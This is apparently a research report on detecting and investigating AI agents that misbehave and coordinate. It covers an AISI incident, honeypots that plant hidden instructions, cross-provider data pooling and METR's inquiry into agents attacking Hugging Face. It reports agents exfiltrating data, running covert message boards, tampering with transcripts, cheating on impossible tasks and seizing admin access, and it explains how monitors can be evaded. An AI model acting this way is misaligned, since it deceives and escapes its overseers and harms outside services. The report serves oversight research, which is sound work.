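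On the morning of 28 July, a network alert led AISI's security team to notice data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began to read the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious code, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The misconduct had begun on 25 July, but the alert was the first sign of it. AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened, and the alert came from its general security monitoring. AISI would probably have taken longer to notice an agent that misbehaved over an ordinary connection.

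The alert also contained no information about contact between agents. AISI discovered this contact only when it reviewed all the runs, using automated scans of the transcripts followed by expert reading. One agent had left public messages on GitHub, the code-hosting site, offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them.

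Such traces are a problem for any tester who assumes that each run is independent of earlier ones. If one run leaves a helpful account on a public website, the next may succeed because of that account rather than the model's ability. The tester would have to search for traces between runs or block the sites where agents could leave them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the material and has since begun building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring.

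Even with the transcripts, AISI couldn't tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour elsewhere, but it is poorly placed to look for it. It can compare models from rival companies, but it sees only its own tests.

### Decoys

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any visitor is worth investigating. Most visitors will be ordinary attack programs. To pick out an agent, the operator can hide an instruction, such as a request to enter a particular word, in text that only a language model is likely to understand. Response times can also help, because a simple program reacts almost instantly and a person usually takes longer than a language model.

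Both tests can fail, for example when a cautious agent ignores the instruction or a curious person follows it. False alarms could also outnumber real agents, as they do for transcript auditors when misconduct is rare. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a decoy built to attract AI hacking agents, recorded more than 800,000 attempts from its ten busiest addresses alone. At that volume, an error rate of one in 100,000 would wrongly flag about eight attempts as coming from agents.

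Eicher and colleagues, who published their work through Swarmchasers, built a decoy for agents they had already found. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, these agents made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, a Chinese map service, often using urlquery.net to get around Amap's protections. On 4 October the researchers published a preliminary report. A message an agent left online soon afterwards suggested the agents had read it. The researchers then added text to the report, invisible to human readers, that offered agents a service that would fetch data for them. They ran the service with the help of a Claude agent and used it to question any agent that replied.

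One agent answered within seven minutes. The researchers asked which model it was and whether it was communicating with other agents, but it described its task instead. It said that it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox only after they had supplied the map data it was looking for, and it refused to give further technical details. Its answer fitted other evidence about where the agents' code ran, but an agent's account of itself is weak evidence, as the agents that called themselves Claude show. The researchers had also helped the agent with the task they were investigating, so they were no longer observing its normal behaviour.

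Eicher and colleagues found no evidence that these agents coordinated. The agents behaved alike and seemed to have received some of the same inputs, which suggests a common cause. The researchers therefore call them a fleet and reserve "swarm" for agents that coordinate.

### Measuring bot traffic

Network operators and website owners see far more agents than any decoy, but they learn less about each one. They usually classify automated visitors in four ways:

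- by the label that a program sends with each request
- by whether its address is on a list that the provider has published
- by a digital signature, if the agent uses one
- by the pattern of its requests, such as their speed and regularity

Addresses are harder to fake than labels, which are easy to copy, but the published lists of addresses may be incomplete. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs honeypots to study internet attacks, found that visitors from addresses right next to OpenAI's published ranges behaved like visitors from within them, and concluded that they also belonged to OpenAI. It saw far fewer visits that might have come from Anthropic. One visitor with Anthropic's label asked the honeypot for an EU legal document. Such a label can identify a program that fetches pages for an AI company, but it doesn't show whether an agent sent the program or what the agent was trying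 to do.

Observers can easily misread this kind of data. For *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) set up a web page to record how OpenAI's agent identified itself. A feature of Cloudflare, a network company, caused search engines' crawlers to visit the page too, but he wrongly concluded that the agent was leaking web addresses to them.

Changes in traffic volume may be more useful than labels. DSE wiki normally received about one edit every six months, so a count of weekly requests would have revealed the surge in June without anyone reading a post. Vanderbilt University's public website statistics showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news page, and DeGraff linked some of them to agents because they contained queries for FBI crime data. A network operator could also look for groups of addresses that suddenly start visiting many neglected websites at once. Because encryption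 hides the content of the traffic, the operator would still need the sites' own logs to rule out an ordinary crawler or spammer.

### Autonomous posts on Moltbook

Matt Schlicht, who heads Octane AI, started Moltbook, which Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* describes as a site like Reddit. Everyone can see that the accounts are supposed to be agents, but it is hard for researchers to distinguish what the agents write on their own initiative from what people tell them to write.

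*Best Of Moltbook* informally checks whether agents write the site's text, using two kinds of evidence. Comments appeared too quickly for people to have written them all, and when the author asked their own agent to take part, its comments resembled the others. This is reasonable evidence that agents produce much of the text, but it can't show whether a human or an agent had the idea for a particular post. The author accepts that any especially interesting post might have been a human's idea.

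Another check is the regularity of an account's posts, which *The Moltbook Illusion* uses. One simple measure of it is the coefficient of variation:

$$CV=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

Suppose one account posts at intervals of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours, and another at intervals of 0.5, 9, 0.5 and 6 hours. Both average four hours, but the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.02 for the first and 0.91 for the second. The first account is probably following a schedule, while a person may be prompting the second.

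The timing of posts can mislead in both directions. A person can write an agent's opinions into its instructions once and let it post them on schedule, which would make the account look autonomous. An agent that replies whenever it receives a message will look irregular even if nobody is prompting it. If an account has only two posts, there is only one gap between them, so its regularity can't be measured.

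To measure the test's error rate, researchers need accounts whose history they know. They could leave some agents to run untouched, prompt others by hand, and count how often the test misclassifies each kind. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time for both. If people prompted 90 of 100 widely shared posts, the test would label nine of those 90 as autonomous, along with nine of the ten that agents wrote unprompted. Half of the posts labelled autonomous would then be the work of people. The label would be right much more often on routine comments if agents wrote most of them unprompted, so an error rate measured on ordinary accounts doesn't show how far to trust the label on a widely shared post.

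### Comparing the sources

How soon agent activity is reported depends heavily on whether anyone is already watching. The activity dating from 6 March that Cable and colleagues found went unreported for more than six months. Once volunteers knew that urlquery.net's records contained traces of agents, they published a report on the agents in Tencent's cloud within six days of those agents' first activity, while the agents were still running.

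| Source | Coverage | Attribution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public edit histories | Posts on sites that keep open, lasting logs | Names, addresses and visits by staff; OpenAI confirmed the wiki case | 103 days from the first DSE wiki edit to publication |
| Public scan records | Requests to many websites, except private scans | Shared targets, tactics and timing; uncertain for much of the activity | 201 days for the March activity, six for the agents in Tencent's cloud |
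| Outside testers | Full transcripts, but only of their own runs | Certain, because the tester launched the agents | About three days to AISI's first alert |
| Decoys | Agents that find the decoy and respond to it | Whatever the agents disclose, which may be wrong | Minutes, once an agent responds |
| Network traffic | Many sites at once, usually without content | Good for agents that sign their requests, weak for those on rented servers | Potentially the same day |
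| Timing of Moltbook posts | Accounts with enough posts to show a pattern | Whether someone is probably prompting the agent, but not who | Usually days, because the test needs several posts |

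## Combining records held by competing companies

Suppose agents running on three rival providers' models begin to use an obscure public wiki as a message board. On an ordinary day, each provider's agents send the wiki about 100 requests, with a standard deviation of 10. Each provider raises an alarm when its own count reaches 130, three standard deviations above normal. One day the agents send 60 extra requests, split evenly among the providers, so each provider counts 120 and raises no alarm.

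If the providers added their counts together, they would find 360 requests where they expected 300. As long as the three counts vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sqrt{10^2+10^2+10^2}\approx 17.3$$

so 360 is about 3.5 standard deviations above normal, which is enough for an alarm. The case is hypothetical, since nobody has yet documented agents from rival providers coordinating.

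Each provider could instead lower its own threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. A provider watching 10,000 similar websites would get about 230 false alarms a day at a threshold of two standard deviations, compared with about 14 at three.

Pooling helps less if the counts tend to rise together, as when a news story sends all three providers' agents to the same site. If each pair of providers' counts has a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the total rises to 21.2, and 360 requests is only 2.8 standard deviations above normal.

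The table shows four ways to combine records.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of indicators | Account names, addresses or credentials that a company finds suspicious | Matches with other companies' records | Every company that receives the list |
| Central repository | Detailed records of activity | Answers to any question the records can support | The operator and everyone it gives access to |
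| Joint computation on encrypted data | Encrypted records, or random-looking pieces of them | The answer to a question agreed in advance | The software, and enough participants not to combine what they hold |
| Pooled summary statistics | Totals, such as daily requests to each site | Trends and unusual totals | Whoever adds up the totals |

### Exchanging indicators

An indicator is a trace, such as an account name or address, that links activity seen in two places. Exchanging indicators is the design that takes the least work, and it has already worked once. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered from matching credentials that they were investigating the same attack. But both companies already knew something was wrong. In the wiki example, no provider has a reason to list the wiki as suspicious.

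The providers could compare longer lists. Each could list every site where its agents' activity was at least two standard deviations above normal that day. Each list would contain the wiki and about 230 other sites, nearly all of them there by chance. If the counts are independent, the expected number of sites that appear on all three lists by chance is only

$$10{,}000\times 0.0228^3\approx 0.12$$

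so a site on all three lists would be well worth investigating. The method would miss a group that kept its activity low at one provider. The lists would also show competitors what a provider's customers were doing, so companies would want to hide everything except the matches.

Companies can compare their lists by hashing them, but a rival can often work out the original entries by guessing. Two companies that put the same address through the same hash function get the same fingerprint, so they can compare fingerprints without exchanging addresses. IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in under five seconds and recover every IPv4 address on a rival's list. Website names and account names are often guessable too. Adding a secret word to each item before hashing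 it would stop outsiders, but every participant would need to know the word and could still make guesses.

Private set intersection solves this problem by giving each company its own secret. Suppose companies A and B each have three indicators.

1. Both companies use the same public hash function to turn each indicator into a number below 107. A gets 10, 25 and 50, and B gets 25, 33 and 71.
2. A chooses a secret number, 3. It raises each of its hashes to the power of 3, divides by 107 and keeps the remainder. It sends the results to B.
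3. B does the same to its own hashes with a secret of 5, and sends the results to A.
4. Each company applies its own secret to the list it received. B returns A's list in the original order.
5. A compares the two lists, which now carry both secrets.

| Company | Hashed indicator | After the owner's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 37 | 39 |
| A | 25 | 3 | **29** |
| A | 50 | 24 | 5 |
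| B | 25 | 56 | **29** |
| B | 33 | 36 | 4 |
| B | 71 | 59 | 46 |

The number 29 appears on both lists, so A knows that B also has its second indicator. This works because the order of the powers makes no difference:

$$(h^3)^5=(h^5)^3$$

A can't test guesses about B's other indicators, because it would need B's secret to turn a guess into a number it could compare. The numbers in this example are small enough that A could try every possible secret, but real systems use numbers too large for this to be feasible.

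The method doesn't prevent A from putting guesses on its own list. If A added the address of one of B's customers, a match would reveal that the customer was on B's list. Limiting how long the lists can be and how often they can be compared would make such probing harder. The method also finds only exact matches, so it will miss a web address that one company records with a final slash and the other records without it.

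### A central repository and the US Consolidated Audit Trail

Analysts can use a central repository to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the companies submitted their records. This matters for agents because few people would have known before May 2026 to look for messages on package servers or old wikis.

Finance has a repository of this kind, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which holds records of US securities trading for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other regulators. It covers every quote, order, route and trade, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty*, so regulators can follow an order from a broker to the exchange that executes it. The SEC's original rules also required a common code for each customer, so that regulators could link the trades of someone who split a scheme among several brokers.

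Building the CAT had cost \$518 million by the end of 2022, almost eight times the original estimate, as InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire* reports. By 2023 it cost almost \$200 million a year to run, nearly four times what the SEC had projected. The SEC has since cut costs, partly through an order that let the exchanges scale back some requirements, described in InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025). The SEC estimates that it saved up to \$94.1 million in the 2025 budget, according to MLex's *US SEC says it cut up to \$94.1 million* (2026). CAT LLC, the company that runs the database, still expected to spend \$156.4 million in 2026, according to its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025).

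The exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) database. In 2023 the SEC issued an order allowing the exchanges to pass all the costs on to brokers. The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, and the trading company Citadel Securities challenged the order. A federal appeals court threw it out in July 2025 but left the database intact (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). With no approved way to raise money, CAT LLC budgeted for no revenue in 2026 and expected to use up its reserve in the third quarter.

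FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement funding model, which splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Berry and Coleman's (2026) *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* supports the same two organisations' new challenge to an SEC order.

Privacy is also in dispute. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which filed a brief against the 2023 funding order, calls the CAT one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in finance. A repository of complete agent transcripts would be far more intrusive. A more limited one could hold only times, websites and coded account names, leaving the transcripts with the providers. Even that would attract hackers, possibly including the agents it was meant to monitor.

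AI companies would probably have the same argument about costs. They also have no equivalent of the SEC, which could order exchanges and brokers to build and fill the database.

### Calculating with encrypted records

The three providers in the wiki example could find their total without revealing their individual counts. Each provider splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others.

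| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 500 | −310 | −70 | 120 |
| B's count | −240 | 95 | 265 | 120 |
| C's count | 33 | 410 | −323 | 120 |
| Sum | 293 | 195 | −128 | **360** |

Each provider adds up the pieces it holds and publishes only the sum. The three sums add up to 360, the correct total. This is a simple case of secure multi-party computation. Real systems choose the pieces so that a single piece reveals nothing about the count it came from.

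However, the total itself can reveal private information. If A and B work together, they can subtract their own counts from 360 and learn that C's count was 120. A more elaborate calculation could reveal only whether the total had reached the alarm threshold of 352. A and B would then learn less, though they could still infer from an alarm that C's count was at least 112.

Another approach, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the providers could send encrypted records to a central server that could not read them. Both approaches suit questions that the participants can define in advance, such as whether requests to a site have passed a threshold. They would be much less useful to an investigator browsing the records for an unfamiliar pattern.

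### Summary statistics and the cost of hiding small groups

The providers could publish daily totals for each site instead of using encryption. A total reveals less than a list of accounts, but it can still expose a customer. If only one company's agents use a site, the site's total describes that company.

Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to the total. A method satisfies it if, for any two sets of records $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one agent, and any set of possible results $S$,

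$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)$$

where $M$ is the method that produces the published result. The number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection. When it is small, the published total would be almost equally likely with or without any one agent, so an observer can learn little about that agent.

A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of requests the noise has to hide. The table shows how this would affect the wiki alarm.

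| Protection | Standard deviation of the total | Size of the 60 extra requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 3.5 standard deviations |
| One request per agent, $\varepsilon=1$ | 17.4 | 3.5 standard deviations |
| One request per agent, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 22.4 | 2.7 standard deviations |
| The same, but each provider adds its own noise | 30.0 | 2.0 standard deviations |
| Customers with up to 20 requests each, $\varepsilon=1$ | 33.2 | 1.8 standard deviations |

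Moderate protection for single agents barely affects detection here. Strong protection hides the group, especially if the providers add the noise themselves because they don't trust anyone else to do it. Protecting customers is harder, because one customer may run many agents. If all 60 requests came from a single customer, any method that successfully hid that customer would also hide the group.

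No cleverer test can get around this. If a monitor raises false alarms at a rate $f$, its chance of catching a group of $k$ agents can be no higher than

$$e^{k\varepsilon}f$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor could catch at most 2.7% of groups of 20. Publishing totals repeatedly makes the choice harder, because each new total reveals a little more. Under the simplest accounting, 30 daily totals with $\varepsilon=0.1$ give the same guarantee as one result with $\varepsilon=3$. Differentially private totals would therefore work better for tracking trends that involve thousands of agents than for finding a few dozen.

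### What banks gained from pooling in Project Aurora

Banks face much the same problem as the three providers, since money launderers spread payments over several banks. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, measured how much pooling records might help. Its *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses through 29 financial institutions in six countries. The researchers planted laundering networks in the data and tested how many of the launderers different systems could find.

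| Monitoring system | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone, with fixed rules | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Each bank alone, with machine learning | More than 50% | About 40% |
| National pools, with privacy protection | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| National pools that train a shared model | About 70% | Over 75% |
| International pool, with privacy protection | About 75% | About 80% |
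| International pool, without privacy protection | About 80% | More than 75% |
| Banks keep their data but train a shared model | Between 60% and 70% | About 40% |

BIS found that pooling records with privacy protection detected up to three times as many launderers as current methods. But much of that gain came from replacing fixed rules with machine learning, which more than doubled detection even when each bank worked alone. Pooling raised the share of launderers detected from somewhat over 50% to about 80%. The cut in false alarms may be more valuable to a provider whose staff already have too many alerts to check.

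The last row of the table covers federated learning, in which each bank trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. The banks learned from one another what laundering looks like, but each could still see only its own payments. They often missed the links between launderers at different banks, and federated learning reduced false alarms by no more than training a model at each bank alone. Similarly, AI providers that shared a better detector but no records could still each see only 120 requests.

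Privacy protection seems to have worsened results in the international pool by about five percentage points. BIS first hoped to encrypt everything with homomorphic encryption, but the encrypted data were too large to process, even on machines with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. The researchers therefore encrypted only the sensitive identifiers and added noise to the rest. They suggested testing private set intersection and secure multi-party computation later. They also warned that encrypted records are not necessarily anonymous, and that an attacker might reconstruct private data from the changes to a shared model.

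Project Aurora probably makes pooling look easier than it would be in practice. Every bank recorded the same information in the same format, with nothing missing. The models learned from labelled examples of two kinds of laundering, whose patterns stayed the same over time. AI companies have few labelled examples of coordination between agents, and none that involve rival companies. BIS called for tests with real data, and the project's second phase, which began in 2025, aims to run them.

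### What AI companies share in late 2026

The main channel between rival AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information it covers:

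- weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as those related to biological weapons, hacking or model autonomy

The agreement covers agent behaviour only in limited cases. A company could share evidence that its model was able to act autonomously, or the address of someone who attacked it. Members may also use what they receive to improve systems that detect anomalous behaviour. But none of the three categories clearly covers routine records of what agents did, or a harmless-looking wiki that several companies' agents had started to use. The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that members receive information they can act on.

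Outsiders know little about how well the agreement works. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found it unclear how exactly the agreement was being implemented and used. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but it gives no figures. The Forum also plans to try sharing with non-member AI companies.

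Rivals can cooperate more closely when they face a common threat. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Detecting attempts to steal a model's abilities may well require companies to compare suspicious accounts, as finding coordinated agents would. But a company that shares records of its own agents may be revealing its own failure, whereas a company that shares information about espionage is the victim.

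The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (August 2026) comes closer to covering agents. It describes a Shared AI Findings Exchange, where organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. The exchange would notify affected organisations, look for recurring failures and publish detection rules that others could use. It is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Draft deadlines include 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

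Reports of near misses could be the most valuable part of the exchange. Security specialist Jacob Krell, quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), points out that an agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely makes the news, although other organisations may run similar agents. More than 120 organisations belong to the alliance behind the proposal. The Linux Foundation names five that helped write the draft, including Hugging Face and Nvidia, but none of the five is a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The exchange would also depend on someone noticing an incident first, so it would not detect activity that looked normal to every provider.

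Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour in September 2026. Some cases involved agents that created message boards. Many came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm. Even so, private set intersection could quickly show whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases had any accounts or websites in common.

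Government channels are also at an early stage. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group in which AI developers and essential services share information about software vulnerabilities. In November, a federal task force discussed reporting standards for AI developers, but Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) describes no new requirement. OpenAI has published a framework for reporting misalignment, which includes unauthorised actions by its models. Competitors can read the resulting reports, but OpenAI warns that they do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

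None of these channels regularly combines activity records from rival providers to look for coordinated agents. For now, a marketplace may be better placed to arrange this, because it could require suppliers' agents to share monitoring data as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues suggest that such a system could also trigger an automatic halt when suspicious patterns appear.

### An observatory for influence campaigns

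Detecting influence campaigns requires the same kind of pooling between social networks. A campaign spread over several networks might look like a few enthusiastic users on each one, much as the wiki requests looked ordinary to each provider. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of AI agents could pose as ordinary people, adapt to the communities they join and shift opinion on a large scale. They propose an AI Influence Observatory that would bring together evidence about such campaigns.

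The proposal does not specify which records to pool. Networks could exchange lists of suspicious accounts, but the same campaign might use different names on each network. They could compare hashed posts, but an agent can change the hash by changing one word. Comparing the meaning and timing of posts would work better, but would require the networks to share much more. AI providers could help by checking whether their models wrote the suspicious posts, if they had kept the output.

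The observatory would also need an operator people trusted. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) calls for regional monitoring of influence operations in Africa, with Mali and Ethiopia as its main cases. In Ethiopia, the state has run organised online influence campaigns. If the observatory gave such a government access to account data, the government could use it to find its critics. Publishing summary statistics and letting independent researchers examine the underlying accounts would reduce that danger, but a small campaign might then be hard to see. The paper regards fully developed AI swarms as a plausible near-future threat, so the staff of an observatory set up now would have few confirmed examples to learn from.

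### What no design fixes

All four designs fail if important companies do not join. If one of the three providers refused, the other two would count 240 requests where they expected 200. That is only 2.8 standard deviations above normal, so it would not trigger the alarm. Agents or their operators could also move to the provider that had refused.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so no agreement between providers can cover every agent. If a third of the agents ran this way, no provider would hold their records. The wiki would still receive their requests, so a pool that included platforms' records could cover some of this activity.

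Companies also record the same events differently. Suppose one provider starts its day at midnight in California while the other two use UTC. If this splits the provider's 20 extra requests evenly between two days, the total for the busiest day falls to 350, just under the threshold. One provider might also count failed attempts as requests, while another counts only successful ones. Common definitions would help, but the companies would have to agree on them before collecting the data.

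Participants can also submit false data. A provider that wanted to hide its agents' activity could report its usual 100 requests, which would reduce the total to 340 and prevent an alarm. A dishonest company could put a competitor's address on a list of suspicious indicators. BIS warns that criminals and hostile states might try to corrupt pooled financial data. Encryption makes false data harder to spot because participants can't inspect each other's submissions. They could compare the total with the wiki's server log and find a shortfall of 20 requests, but they wouldn't necessarily know which provider caused it.

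## Investigating after an alarm

An alarm gives investigators a place to start. They still have to find out which agents took part, what those agents did and how they influenced one another. The most detailed public example is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack that METR published in August 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Between them, OpenAI and the investigators took nine steps, and they repeated several as more data arrived:

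1. Agree which questions, dates and records the investigation covers.
2. Preserve the records before anyone changes or deletes them.
3. Select the transcripts to study.
4. Trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them.
5. Test how much of the activity is missing.
6. Work out when each action took place.
7. Classify what the agents did.
8. Test whether the records are genuine.
9. Report the findings, and say what the company removed.

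### Seven questions, eighteen days

On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, and collaboration between agents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, had contributed to their misbehaviour. METR concluded that it largely had, because impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way.

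OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These dates excluded the training runs in May, when agents first left messages for one another, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how training produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done anything worse, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked.

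These limits kept METR from testing a promising explanation for why agents accepted assignments from others on the message board. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

### Preserving the records

OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The copy contained about 20 million files and directories, of which 1.2 million began with the prefix that agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of larger files. METR pieced many of them together and counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. With an OpenAI researcher's help, it also examined the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate communication.

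By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran the server, so they could have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI made its copy. In the transcripts it had, METR saw agents sometimes try this but saw none succeed. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the board much, but it had no transcripts from the break-in to OpenAI's systems, when the agents had the most power to change the board. If OpenAI had regularly saved copies where agents could not reach them, METR could have compared the versions.

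Other records disappeared by accident when an agent's sandbox reset. Each reset erased the latest part of the agent's transcript and memory but left its messages on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had found messages it did not remember sending.

### Why the first 285 transcripts were not enough

OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts for the first visit and later added about 200 more. It found them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search can miss agents that planned or helped with the attack without using any of the search terms.

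On its second visit, METR tested the set by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for their authors. Fifteen concerned the attack, but METR found the authors of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of them to the set. Allowing for authors it had overlooked, OpenAI estimated the true figure at roughly 30%, which means that a search designed to find the attackers had missed about 70% of the messages about the attack.

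METR had asked for broader data on 3 August, before the second visit. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing transcripts, saying that collecting the rest would take substantial extra time. After the test, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for a third visit, this time found by searching for any agent that had used the main board. With the earlier set, METR now had about 1,300.

The broader set allowed METR to correct some basic misunderstandings. It had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. The word was actually part of an agent's name, usually that of the agent that organised much of the work. After the second visit, METR had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Now it could also see what agents had read before they acted, which allowed it to reconstruct projects involving dozens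 or hundreds of agents.

### How much was still missing

METR repeated the completeness check on the larger set. It randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July. An AI analyst then searched every transcript for the action that had produced each message.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
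| Found the agent, but a reset had erased the action | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 101 messages instead of 100. METR writes that it traced six messages to an agent without finding the exact action, but the table lists seven, so one row is probably off by one. Based on the figures in the text, METR found the agent behind 99 of the 100 messages.

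A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about the other messages. The lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the true share $p$ at which a sample would contain 99 or more traceable messages only 2.5% of the time:

$$100p^{99}(1-p)+p^{100}=0.025$$

This gives 94.6%, and the corresponding calculation for the upper end gives 99.97%. For the 93 messages that METR traced to an exact action, the interval is 86.1% to 97.1%.

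METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. Both are reasonable best estimates, but the sample alone can't rule out slightly less than 95% for the first or 87% for the second. A sample of 1,000 with the same success rate would have raised the lower end of the range for the first figure to about 98%.

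The interval also assumes that the AI analyst matched the messages correctly. METR had told it to try creative methods when a search failed, which might have encouraged some false matches. One way to measure false matches is to remove a few authors' transcripts and count how often the analyst still claims to find the author.

The check could not detect agents that read the board without posting, or that communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package server. If so, and METR had the exact action behind 93% of the board's messages, it had the actions behind about 88% of all those messages. METR also found agents sharing files through outside services, though its searches suggest that this was a small part of their communication.

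### Putting events in order

To show that one agent influenced another, an investigator has to know which acted first. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover these with the time and computing power available, so METR looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a website's response. For actions between two such moments, it assumed that every step took equally long:

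$$t_i=t_a+\frac{i-a}{b-a}\,(t_b-t_a)$$

where $t_i$ is the estimated time of step $i$, and $a$ and $b$ are the nearest steps with known times. If an agent saw that it was 10:00 and, ten steps later, that it was 10:20, the formula would put the third step at 10:06. But if the first step had taken 15 minutes, the third would really have ended at about 10:16.

METR tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the other known times. Over about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so these tests are little evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without one. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

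The estimated times are accurate enough to follow the attack from one morning to the next, but not always to establish who acted first. METR found three agents that seemed to have falsified records before another agent announced the method that spread. The three might have discovered the method independently, or the times might be wrong. In another case, the falsification appeared to come before the message board existed, which METR attributes to an error.

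### Twelve searches through every transcript

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as joining the attack, helping other agents without any clear benefit, or deceiving people. The model explained what was happening in each relevant passage and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other AI analysts then read the highest-rated passages and some chosen at random, and wrote reports for the human investigators.

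The results of such a search depend heavily on the definition of the behaviour. With a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches found around 50%, but they used a looser definition and included some other ways of tampering with the scoring. People can check rare behaviour more directly. A search for agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct found ten passages, of which three to six were genuine. None of those agents went on to alert anyone.

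In six days, METR did not have time to read much of the analysis the searches produced on large joint projects or on how agents organised themselves into teams. That analysis probably contained some of the best evidence on collective behaviour.

OpenAI sped up the searches by raising METR's rate limit, the amount of text the model would process in a minute, from 40 million tokens to 180 million and then 400 million. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all once would take about 2.7 hours at the original limit and 16 minutes at the final one. Twelve searches would take more than 32 hours at the original limit and a little over three at the final one.

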